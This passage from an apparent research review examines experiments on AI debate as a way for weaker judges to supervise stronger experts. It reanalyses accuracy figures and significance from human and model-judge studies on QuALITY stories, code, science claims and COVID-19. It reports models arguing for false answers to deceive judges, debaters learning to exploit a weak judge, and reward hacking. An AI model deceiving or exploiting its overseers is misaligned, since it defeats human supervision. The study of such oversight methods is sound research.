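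| GPT-4 debate | 87 | 78% | 3.8 | 127 | −1.20 |
| GPT-4 consultancy | 76 | 80% | 4.2 | 169 | −1.16 |

Judges of human debates saw only 3.5% of the story on average, but their accuracy rose from about 50% to 84%. This is a strong result, since Michael and colleagues estimate that the highest accuracy the questions allow is 92.5%. Debates were shorter than consultancies and gave judges fewer quotations, so judges' higher accuracy in debates did not come from seeing more of the text.

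The judges' scores are less impressive. A judge who said 50% at the start and stopped there would have scored −1, and only human debate had a better average, at −0.89. The penalty for extra rounds lowered that average by about 0.13 (2.7 rounds × 0.05). Without it, the judges averaged about −0.76, whereas a judge who said 84% every time and was right 84% of the time would have averaged −0.63. Overconfidence explains the shortfall, since judges in human debates who were at least 95% sure were right only 88% of the time.

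The ten-point difference between human debate and human consultancy is barely statistically significant (p = 0.04). The percentages in the study's error analysis imply that judges were wrong in 24 of 154 debates and 25 of 96 consultancies, so their accuracy was 84.4% in debates and 74.0% in consultancies. The standard error of the difference is √(0.844 × 0.156/154 + 0.740 × 0.260/96), or about 5.3 points, which gives a 95% confidence interval of roughly 0 to 21 points. If judges had made one more mistake in the debates, p would have been about 0.06.

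This calculation assumes that the sessions were independent, but the same people judged many of them, and some stories and questions appeared more than once. Participants also joined and left during the study, and the group introduced consultancy only in June 2023, four months after it had started collecting debates. A model that allowed for differences between judges gave p = 0.0487. Michael and colleagues found little evidence that the story or question much affected whether judges were right. Debate probably helped, but the size of the effect could be anywhere from negligible to very large.

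With GPT-4, debate and consultancy did not differ significantly. GPT-4 quoted much less than people did and often repeated itself; 35% of the material it quoted in debates had already been used. It was also worse at deceiving the judge, succeeding 13% of the time as a consultant defending a wrong answer, compared with 40% for human consultants. An opponent has less to add when the judge can already tell that the consultant is lying. These results come from a 2023 model and are weak evidence of what current models could do.

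### Readers' objections

When habryka (2023) shared the study on the AI Alignment Forum, in a post called *Debate helps supervise human experts*, one reader objected to the word "promising" in the study's abstract. The reader considered the result negative and suspected that academic researchers would have presented any result as good news for debate. Only one pair of the four formats differed significantly in accuracy (p = 0.04), and the reader wondered whether the researchers had corrected for multiple comparisons. The reader was sceptical of debate but had still expected a larger effect.

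Another reader replied that members of the same group had already reported in the titles of two papers that debate did not help. This is a good answer to the charge of bias, since people who spin every result as positive do not choose such titles, but it does not make the new result more precise. Someone could argue that a third attempt is more likely to succeed by luck, because three independent tests of a nonexistent effect have a 14% chance of producing at least one p-value below 0.05 (1 − 0.95³). But the three studies tested quite different formats, so this is at most a reason for caution.

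Julian Michael, the first author, replied that he considered the result positive. He explained that from the start his team had cared most about the comparison between human debate and human consultancy, and that they had not corrected for multiple comparisons. No correction is needed if that was the main test, but if all six possible pairs of formats count equally, the usual threshold of 0.05 falls to about 0.008 and the result misses it by a wide margin. He also said that each human debate took about two hours of people's time, which explains the small sample, and that a persistent judge makes consultancy hard to beat.

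A second member of the team argued that careful judges could have avoided many of the mistakes in debates, but that mistakes in consultancy were harder to prevent. He and Michael had judged 36 of the human debates between them, all correctly, and he guessed that more careful judges could reach at least 90%. Without those 36, accuracy in human debates falls to about 80% (94 of 118). Removing the top scorers always lowers an average, but these two had also helped design the experiment. Michael noted that they did comparatively worse in the other formats, so the advantage of debate may be smaller for the remaining judges.

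Bowman (2023), in *Adversarial Scalable Oversight for Truthfulness*, was less optimistic about further gains. The debates had taken many months of intensive work, and he thought there might be few easy ways left to raise accuracy on QuALITY. He wanted harder questions, on which even careful judges with plenty of resources would need the debaters.

### Judges who stopped after one round

In 25% of the wrong decisions in human debates, the judge had ended the debate after a single round, before either side could challenge the other's opening statement. In another 8%, the judge had ended it immediately after switching sides, so nobody could respond to the new reasoning.

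One single-round debate was about *The Avenger*, a story that opens with the narrator, Robert, having killed a man called Peter. The judge had to decide whether Robert felt any emotion about the killing or had given himself over to cold logic. The honest debater quoted Robert's description of a tear on his cheek. The judge found this case weak, expected no useful follow-up and ended the debate with 70% confidence in the wrong answer.

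Michael and colleagues think that stronger incentives or a compulsory extra round would easily fix the problem of judges deciding too early. That may be too hopeful, because the 25% of mistakes made after one round come from only six debates. The error rate in these short debates also depends on how many correct decisions came after one round. If a quarter of all debates ended after one round, they were no less accurate than the rest. If only a tenth did, judges were wrong in about six of 15, and stopping early was a serious mistake. Judges also chose when to stop, and may have stopped early when a question seemed easy or when both debaters were unhelpful.

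### Whether the redesign fixed the problem

The 2023 redesign changed much more than these three things, so they may not explain why the longer debates worked when the short ones had failed.

| Feature | Single-turn (2022) | Two-turn (2022) | Interactive (2023) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judge's view of the story | Full text for 90 seconds | Full text for up to 5 minutes per answer | Debaters' quotations only |
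| Length | One argument per side | One argument and one counter-argument per side | Judge decides |
| Questions from the judge | No | No | Yes |
| Arguments by | Freelance writers | Freelance writers | Mostly experienced debaters |
| Judges | 194 crowdworkers | 16 selected freelancers | People who also debated |
| Judge's response | One of two answers | Seven-position slider | Probabilities |
| Main comparison | Snippets without arguments | Snippets without arguments | Consultancy |

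Any of these changes could have contributed. Experienced debaters may choose better evidence, and judges who also debate may know which tricks to expect. Stricter question selection may have removed cases where both answers were defensible. The study cannot separate these effects, because that would require experiments that vary one factor at a time.

The number of rounds alone is unlikely to explain the difference in results, since the 2023 debates averaged 2.7 rounds, not much longer than the two-turn exchanges. Debaters may have been more honest because their opponents could reply again, but Michael and colleagues did not compare how often debaters made false claims under the two systems.

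Michael and colleagues warn that their accuracy figure from 2023 is not comparable with the earlier ones, because the judges had different access to the story and the questions were selected differently. Judges in 2023 were 84% accurate, compared with 70–71% for single-turn judges who read arguments and 78–83% for two-turn judges when they did not abstain. The unpublished accuracy figures from the two-turn pilot, where judges first answered without the story, would make a closer comparison.

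The most important difference is the comparison. The 2022 experiments tested whether arguments helped judges who already had snippets from both sides, a strong baseline. The 2023 experiments tested whether two opposing experts were better than one expert who might be lying, so a format could pass this test even if it had failed the earlier one.

In the fact-checking experiment by Si and colleagues, the result depended on how often the one-sided explanations were right. People did better with ChatGPT's one-sided explanations than with explanations for both verdicts, but the one-sided explanations were right for about 78% of the claims. If they had been right only half of the time, as in consultancy, the same figures would give about 61% for one-sided explanations ((87 + 35)/2) and 64.5% for two-sided ones ((73 + 56)/2), so the two-sided format would have done better with the same texts. Single-turn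 debate might also have done better than a single, possibly dishonest argument in 2022, but Parrish and colleagues did not test that.

Michael and colleagues did not test how judges would do with both sides' quotations but no arguments. A dishonest consultant can leave out inconvenient evidence, which an opponent in a debate can supply. In 52% of the wrong decisions in consultancies, the judge had failed to get key evidence from a dishonest consultant. Much of debate's advantage could therefore come from the opponent's quotations, which the snippets also provided in 2022. In the exchange about Pashkov, the judge overlooked the word "arms" in a quotation until a debater pointed it out. This suggests that explanations and questions can help beyond the quotations themselves, but one hand-picked transcript cannot show how often they do.

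The positive result is therefore compatible with the negative ones. Arguments may add little when the judge can search the story and see selected quotations from both sides, but debate may still be much safer than trusting one expert when the judge sees only what the experts present. Michael and colleagues argue that hiding the story better models supervision of a system that knows far more than its supervisor. This is reasonable for knowledge that people cannot access, while the 2022 setup is closer to cases where a supervisor has the documents but not the time to read them.

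Michael later stressed that the result came from a single domain. The group also tried debate with a larger expertise gap, asking people who could not program which of two outputs a piece of code would produce. *NYU Code Debates Update/Postmortem* describes two pilots in which language models acted as the experts. Each pilot had ten debates and ten consultancies. Judges were right in eight debates in each pilot, compared with all ten consultancies in the first and nine in the second. The dishonest models argued badly, and one defended its answer by appealing to the function's "metaphorical" logic.

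The group dropped the project but did not report it as a negative result for debate, because an experiment without persuasive liars cannot test a defence against them. With only ten sessions per format, the difference is weak evidence anyway. The group's reasoning makes sense, but if a high score for consultancy makes an experiment invalid, debate is only ever compared with consultancy where consultancy does badly.

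## Later experiments on rounds, judge questions and access to the text

After 2023, researchers separately tested several of the differences between the written debates of 2022 and the interactive ones that followed. Language models argued in all of these experiments and also judged many of them. Researchers can cheaply rerun a debate between models with one feature removed, but people may not respond to the change as models do.

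### One round or several

Anthropic tried single-round debates in 2023. Radhakrishnan (2023), in *Anthropic Fall 2023 Debate Progress Update*, explains that models in the company's earlier attempts had failed to engage with their opponents. In the new experiment, two copies of the company's Claude 2 model each wrote an opening statement for one of two answers to a QuALITY question, without seeing the other's statement. The judge, another version of Claude 2, could not see the story and was told to trust only quotations that a program had found in the text.

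Training rewarded the debaters for convincing the judge, while the judge learned from the correct answers. Over 50 training steps, the judge's accuracy on 500 new questions rose from 73.1% to 77.7%. A judge that saw only the question and the two answers scored about 67% throughout, which shows how much the wording of the options can reveal about the correct answer. Debate without rebuttals therefore raised the accuracy of a judge with no text by 6 to 11 points. This is consistent with the 2022 single-turn result, because people who saw snippets and arguments also did better than people who had only the passage. Radhakrishnan did not report a condition with quotations alone.

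Khan, Hughes and colleagues varied the number of rounds from one to six in *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (2024). Copies of GPT-4-Turbo, an OpenAI model from 2023, debated questions about QuALITY stories that the judge could not see. For each turn, the debater wrote 16 drafts and a separate call to GPT-4-Turbo picked the most persuasive. Model judges were most accurate after one or two rounds. GPT-3.5-Turbo, a weaker judge, became significantly less accurate after the second round, while GPT-4-Turbo stayed about as accurate.

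Khan and colleagues infer that the debater with the wrong answer becomes more persuasive as the debate continues. But in another of their analyses, GPT-4-Turbo scored the individual drafts and gave those for the wrong answer lower scores in later rounds.

*On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs*, by Kenton, Siegel and colleagues at Google DeepMind (2024), reports debates on nine sets of questions with four different models as judges. Cutting the debates from three rounds to one had no significant effect on accuracy, and neither did having the debaters write in turn instead of simultaneously. When debaters take turns, the one who writes second can answer the opponent's last argument without facing a reply, and Michael and colleagues had suspected that this encourages false claims. The DeepMind result is only weak evidence against this, because the debaters had not been trained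 to win and had not learned to exploit the last turn.

In the most recent test, Elasky and colleagues removed the rebuttals from debates about computer code and logic puzzles and again found no measurable change in how well model judges did. Almost all of the benefit came from a critic's first response to a proposed answer.

Some of the transcripts suggest why replies add so little. Kenton and colleagues read 12 debates about logic problems in which their best judge, Gemini 1.5 Pro, had chosen the wrong answer. The judge had made a logical error in 11 of them, and the honest debater had often identified the flaw in the opponent's case. The original debate proposal requires a judge who can recognise a flaw once someone points it out, and this judge could not always do so.

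None of these experiments compared one round with several for human judges, so the two-turn study of 2022 is still the most direct test with people among the experiments discussed here. It was too small to detect a moderate benefit. After an early phase of their study, Khan and colleagues surveyed 16 of their human judges. None said they usually made up their minds after the first round, and 44% thought more than three rounds would be useful.

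### Questions from the judge

The same study by Khan and colleagues is the best test of whether human judges benefit from asking questions. The team recruited 30 people through an annotation company and kept the 21 who agreed most with the others and gave the best explanations. These judges answered 47 QuALITY questions about stories they could not see. In static debate, they read a finished three-round exchange. In interactive debate, they could also comment or ask either debater questions after each round.

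Judges were right in 88% of debates, with or without questions, and in 78% of consultancies. Debate was significantly better in both the static version (p = 0.001) and the interactive one (p = 0.048).

Letting judges ask questions could have raised or lowered accuracy by a few points even though the scores were equal. The study collected 953 human judgments across four formats, or about 238 per format if they were evenly divided. At 88% accuracy, the margin of error for the difference between two formats is then about 6 points (1.96 × √(2 × 0.88 × 0.12/238)), and more if judges tended to fail on the same comprehension questions.

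Khan's team found that model judges did slightly worse when another model questioned the debaters. Elasky and colleagues found no significant effect of judge questions in preliminary tests and left them out of their main experiment. Kenton and colleagues also omitted them, citing the result from Khan's team.

This is hard to reconcile with the 2023 group's informal impression that judges who could not ask questions remained confused about basic points. One possible reason is that debaters who expect no questions have to explain more from the start, and the 2024 debaters may have been better at this. Of the wrong decisions in Khan's debates, only 5% involved a debater who failed to answer a judge's question, while 67% involved an honest debater who had chosen poor quotations. A judge who has not read the story may not know what else to ask for.

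The static debates also had a fixed length, yet judges did at least as well as in the open-ended debates of 2023, where accuracy was 84%. The debaters and questions were different, so this does not show which format is better, but high accuracy evidently does not require open-ended exchanges or judge questions. In both sets of debates, however, the judges could not open the story.

### Hiding the text

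Khan and colleagues asked people to choose an answer with neither the story nor a debate. These people were right 60% of the time, compared with 88% for the judges who read debates. When GPT-4-Turbo was the judge, its accuracy was 48% with neither and 76% with a debate.

The human comparison is weaker than it appears, because the team ran the unaided condition later and on 24 other questions. These produced 480 judgments, but in the worst case, where everyone who answers a question agrees, there are only 24 independent results without help and 47 with debate. The standard error of the difference is then about 11 points (√(0.60 × 0.40/24 + 0.88 × 0.12/47)), and the 95% interval runs from about 6 to 50 points, so debate clearly helped, but the size of the gain is uncertain.

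Kenton and colleagues tested whether this advantage depends on the debaters having information that the judge lacks. In three of their question sets, only the debaters could read the relevant article. In five others, on subjects such as mathematics, logic and science, the judge had the same information as the debaters. Gemini 1.5 Pro was the debater in the main experiments.

When the article was hidden from the judges, three of the four were more accurate after a debate than without help. Gemma 7B, the weakest judge, gained nothing. When nothing was hidden, GPT-3.5 improved significantly (p = 0.037), and Gemini 1.0 Pro improved, but not significantly (p = 0.1). Gemma 7B and Gemini 1.5 Pro did better when they answered directly, without a debate.

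All four judges were more accurate when they could read the article themselves than after a debate. Kenton and colleagues conclude that even a weak model uses information best when given it directly. Khan and colleagues also found that debate helped little when nothing was hidden from the judge. On ten standard tests where the judge and debaters were the same model, debate was better than simpler methods only on TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite common misconceptions.

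These results fit the explanation that judges in 2022 gained little from arguments because they could consult the story. They do not prove it, because the 2022 judges had the whole text but too little time to read it, and none of the later experiments described here tested that condition. A 2026 review of debate research by Carro and colleagues cited both 2022 studies but mentioned no replication of either.

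### Quotations without arguments

One later experiment repeated the central comparison of 2022, but with a model as the judge. Khan and colleagues ran debates in which GPT-4-Turbo could use only quotations, only arguments, or both. The judge, also GPT-4-Turbo, was least accurate with arguments alone, because a debater who didn't have to quote could lie more easily. It was most accurate with quotations alone. Adding arguments lowered accuracy, as it had in the single-turn study, and Khan and colleagues conclude that arguments help the debater defending the wrong answer.

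The judge in this experiment had no other access to the story. Arguments can therefore lower accuracy even when the judge cannot search the text, which weakens the idea that hiding the text is enough to make arguments useful. The result also suggests that much of the gain over unaided judges in hidden-text experiments comes from the quotations. Commenting on the result, Kenton and colleagues call quote verification the dominant contribution to accuracy on QuALITY. They add that people supervising a very capable system may have no such tool.

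Khan's team kept the arguments in its main experiments because it considered them more natural for human readers, and it did not test quotations alone on people. Of the 16 judges surveyed, 81% said they relied mostly on quotations. The arguments may still have helped them, because an argument can show why a quotation matters. Of the studies discussed here, only those from 2022 compared quotations with and without arguments for people choosing between two answers about a story.

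### Judges' earlier beliefs as a baseline

Stories make it easy to hide information, but people seldom have strong opinions about them. Carro and colleagues chose ten scientific and technological developments that few people know well, and wrote ten pairs of statements about each, with one true and one false statement in every pair. Two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 defended the paired statements over three turns of at most 100 words each. Participants read the finished debate and could not question the debaters. There was no hidden passage, so the debaters' advantage was what the model already knew.

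The format resembles the 2022 written debates in length and in the judge's passive role. Each participant judged only one debate, which rules out practice and any influence of one debate on the next. Participants rated their confidence each time they chose a statement.

Human accuracy rose from 41.3% to 57.6% after a debate, a statistically significant increase (p = 0.028). With consultancy, accuracy did not change significantly (51.25% to 48.75%).

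These percentages fit a debate group of 92 people, with 38 right at first and 53 afterwards, and a consultancy group of 80, with 41 right at first and 39 afterwards. On these numbers, the final debate score has a 95% margin of about 10 points either way, a range that includes chance. The two groups' final scores differ by 9 points, with a margin of about 15. The evidence that people in the debate group changed their minds for the better is therefore stronger than the evidence that they ended up more accurate than the consultancy group.

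Debate can improve on judges' own earlier answers much more easily than on answers given with snippets alone, which was the 2022 comparison. Before the debate, Carro's participants had only their existing knowledge. By their second answer, they also had the debaters' facts and reasoning and more time to think, and the gain combines the effects of all of these. The 2022 comparison measured only what the debaters' prose added to the snippets. A study could find a gain like Carro's even if the arguments contributed nothing beyond the facts they contained.

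The starting score also depends on whom the researchers recruit. Carro and colleagues arranged for about half of the judges to hold a true general belief about the topic and half a false one, and wrote each false statement to follow from the false belief. For example, a person who believes that supersonic aircraft never existed, one of the false beliefs in the study, is more likely to accept the claim that US policy on supersonic flight in the 1970s concerned only exploratory research.

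Suppose 60% of people with the true general belief choose the correct statement, compared with 23% of those with the false one. Participants split equally between the two beliefs would start with a score of about 41%, but if four in five held the true belief, the starting score would be about 53%. Balancing the groups lets the researchers see whether debate corrects false beliefs and whether it undermines true ones. But because the groups are balanced, 41.3% does not estimate how often an ordinary group of people would be right.

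The debate group started almost 9 points below 50%, so its accuracy could have risen by up to that much if the debates only made people doubt their first answer and guess again, without learning which statement was true. The consultancy group started near 50% and could not have made a similar gain this way. Guessing does not explain the whole improvement in debate, since the final score was above 50%, but it may make the difference between the two conditions look larger than it is.

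After the debate, some participants answered a question about a different aspect of the topic. For example, someone who had read about US policy might be asked whether an accident in 2000 involved a commercial supersonic flight or a test flight. Accuracy rose from 50.6% to 58.4%, but the reported p-value is 1.0. Such a high value for an 8-point change suggests that the researchers corrected for multiple comparisons. The result does not show whether people had revised their general belief or only their view of the statement under debate.

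Model judges in the same study began with much higher scores. With debate, GPT-5.2's accuracy rose from 84.9% to 90.4% (p = 0.044), while Claude Sonnet 4's fell from 85.3% to 79.0% (p = 0.068). Results from model judges are therefore an unreliable guide to how debate will affect people, or even another model.

### Debates about COVID-19

Rahman, Issaka and colleagues (2025), in *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims*, compared judges' answers before and after debates about COVID-19, a subject on which many people hold firm views. The judges, 34 people with mainstream opinions about the disease and 34 sceptics, assessed whether specific claims about it were true. The debaters were copies of GPT-4o with access to reference sources. Each debate had three rounds, and judges could ask questions during it.

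Accuracy rose from 63.2% to 70.1% in 448 debates and fell from 61.4% to 60.0% in 448 consultancies. Final accuracy differed by 10 points (p < 0.01). The difference was about 15 points for people with mainstream views, largely because consultancy made them less accurate. It was 4.7 points for sceptics, which could have been due to chance (p = 0.2).

Rahman and colleagues also balanced the two groups, but this hardly affected the starting score in debates, which was 64.2% for mainstream participants and 62.0% for sceptics. People cannot work out from their general opinion about the pandemic whether, for example, cloth masks filter less well than surgical ones. The gain was less than half of Carro's, but judges finished more than 12 points higher, so neither the gain nor the final score alone is enough to compare the two studies.

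How debate compares with consultancy also depends on how often the consultant defends the truth. The published breakdown implies that judges were right in about 84% of sessions where the consultant defended the truth and 37% where the consultant defended a falsehood. The average is about 60% because each case made up roughly half of the sessions. If judges responded the same way when the consultant defended the truth more often, consultancy would match debate's 70.1% once the consultant did so in about 70% of sessions (0.70 × 84 + 0.30 × 37 ≈ 70).

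Kenton and colleagues tested something similar with model judges, looking only at cases where the consultant defended the answer it would have chosen itself. On questions with a hidden article, that answer was correct 88% of the time, and judges were more accurate after consultancy than after an equivalent form of debate. But when the consultant was wrong, judges were much more accurate after debate. An opponent is most useful when the expert makes mistakes the judge cannot detect, and a high average score for consultancy can hide those mistakes.

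### When a critic helps with nothing hidden

Elasky and colleagues removed the hidden text and the requirement to defend an assigned answer. One model proposed a solution to a programming problem or a visual logic puzzle, and a second model decided whether to endorse or criticise it. A weaker model, which could see the problem and the solution, judged whether the solution was correct. In the consultancy condition, the proposer defended its solution without a critic.

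The team used macro-F1, a score that gives equal weight to recognising correct and incorrect solutions, so a judge cannot score well by accepting everything. Debate raised this score by 7 to 16 points in three of the five pairings of debaters and judges, mainly because judges accepted fewer wrong solutions. It made no significant difference in the other two.

Debate helped only where the critic was better than the judge at telling correct solutions from incorrect ones. The judge's general ability did not predict which pairings would benefit. The judge also had to test the critic's claims rather than take them on trust. In the two pairings without a gain, judges checked solutions much less often once a critic had spoken. Elasky and colleagues caution that five pairings are too few to establish a general rule.

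The 2022 writers had read the stories and should have met the first condition easily. The second may have been harder to meet in 90 seconds, but the two-turn judges had more time and still did not benefit. Elasky's team also compared debate with a one-sided defence, so its condition predicts when having a critic is better than having none, but not when a written argument is better than the evidence it cites.

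Most of these experiments prompted existing models to argue without training them to win, but researchers have since turned to training. According to Carro and colleagues, one 2026 study found that training through debate with a weaker judge improved mathematical reasoning, although the debaters also learned to exploit the judge's weaknesses. They describe another study as the first evidence that debate training reduces reward hacking, in which a model earns a high score without doing the task as intended.

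| Study and judges | Rounds | Judge questions | Access to the text | Debate compared with | Result for debate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single-turn study (2022), people | 1 | No | Full story, 90 seconds | Snippets alone | About 2 to 3 points lower |
| Two-turn study (2022), people | 2 | No | Full story, up to 5 minutes per answer | Snippets alone | No significant difference |
| Interactive debates (2023), people | Judge decides | Yes | Debaters' quotations | Consultancy | 84% against 74% |
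| Radhakrishnan, models | 1 | No | Debaters' quotations | No help | 77.7% against 67.0% after training |
| Khan and colleagues, people | 3 | With and without | Debaters' quotations | No help; consultancy | 88% against 60% and 78% |
| Khan and colleagues, models | 3 | No | Debaters' quotations | Quotations alone | Lower accuracy |
| Kenton and colleagues, models | 3 | No | Debaters' quotations | No help | Higher for three of four judges |
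| Kenton and colleagues, models | 3 | No | Nothing hidden | No help | Small gain, no gain or loss |
| Rahman and colleagues, people | 3 | Yes | No set text; debaters had sources | Consultancy | 70.1% against 60.0% |
| Carro and colleagues, people | 3 | No | No set text | Judges' earlier answers | 57.6% against 41.3% |
| Elasky and colleagues, models | 2 | No | Nothing hidden | One-sided defence | Better in three of five pairings |
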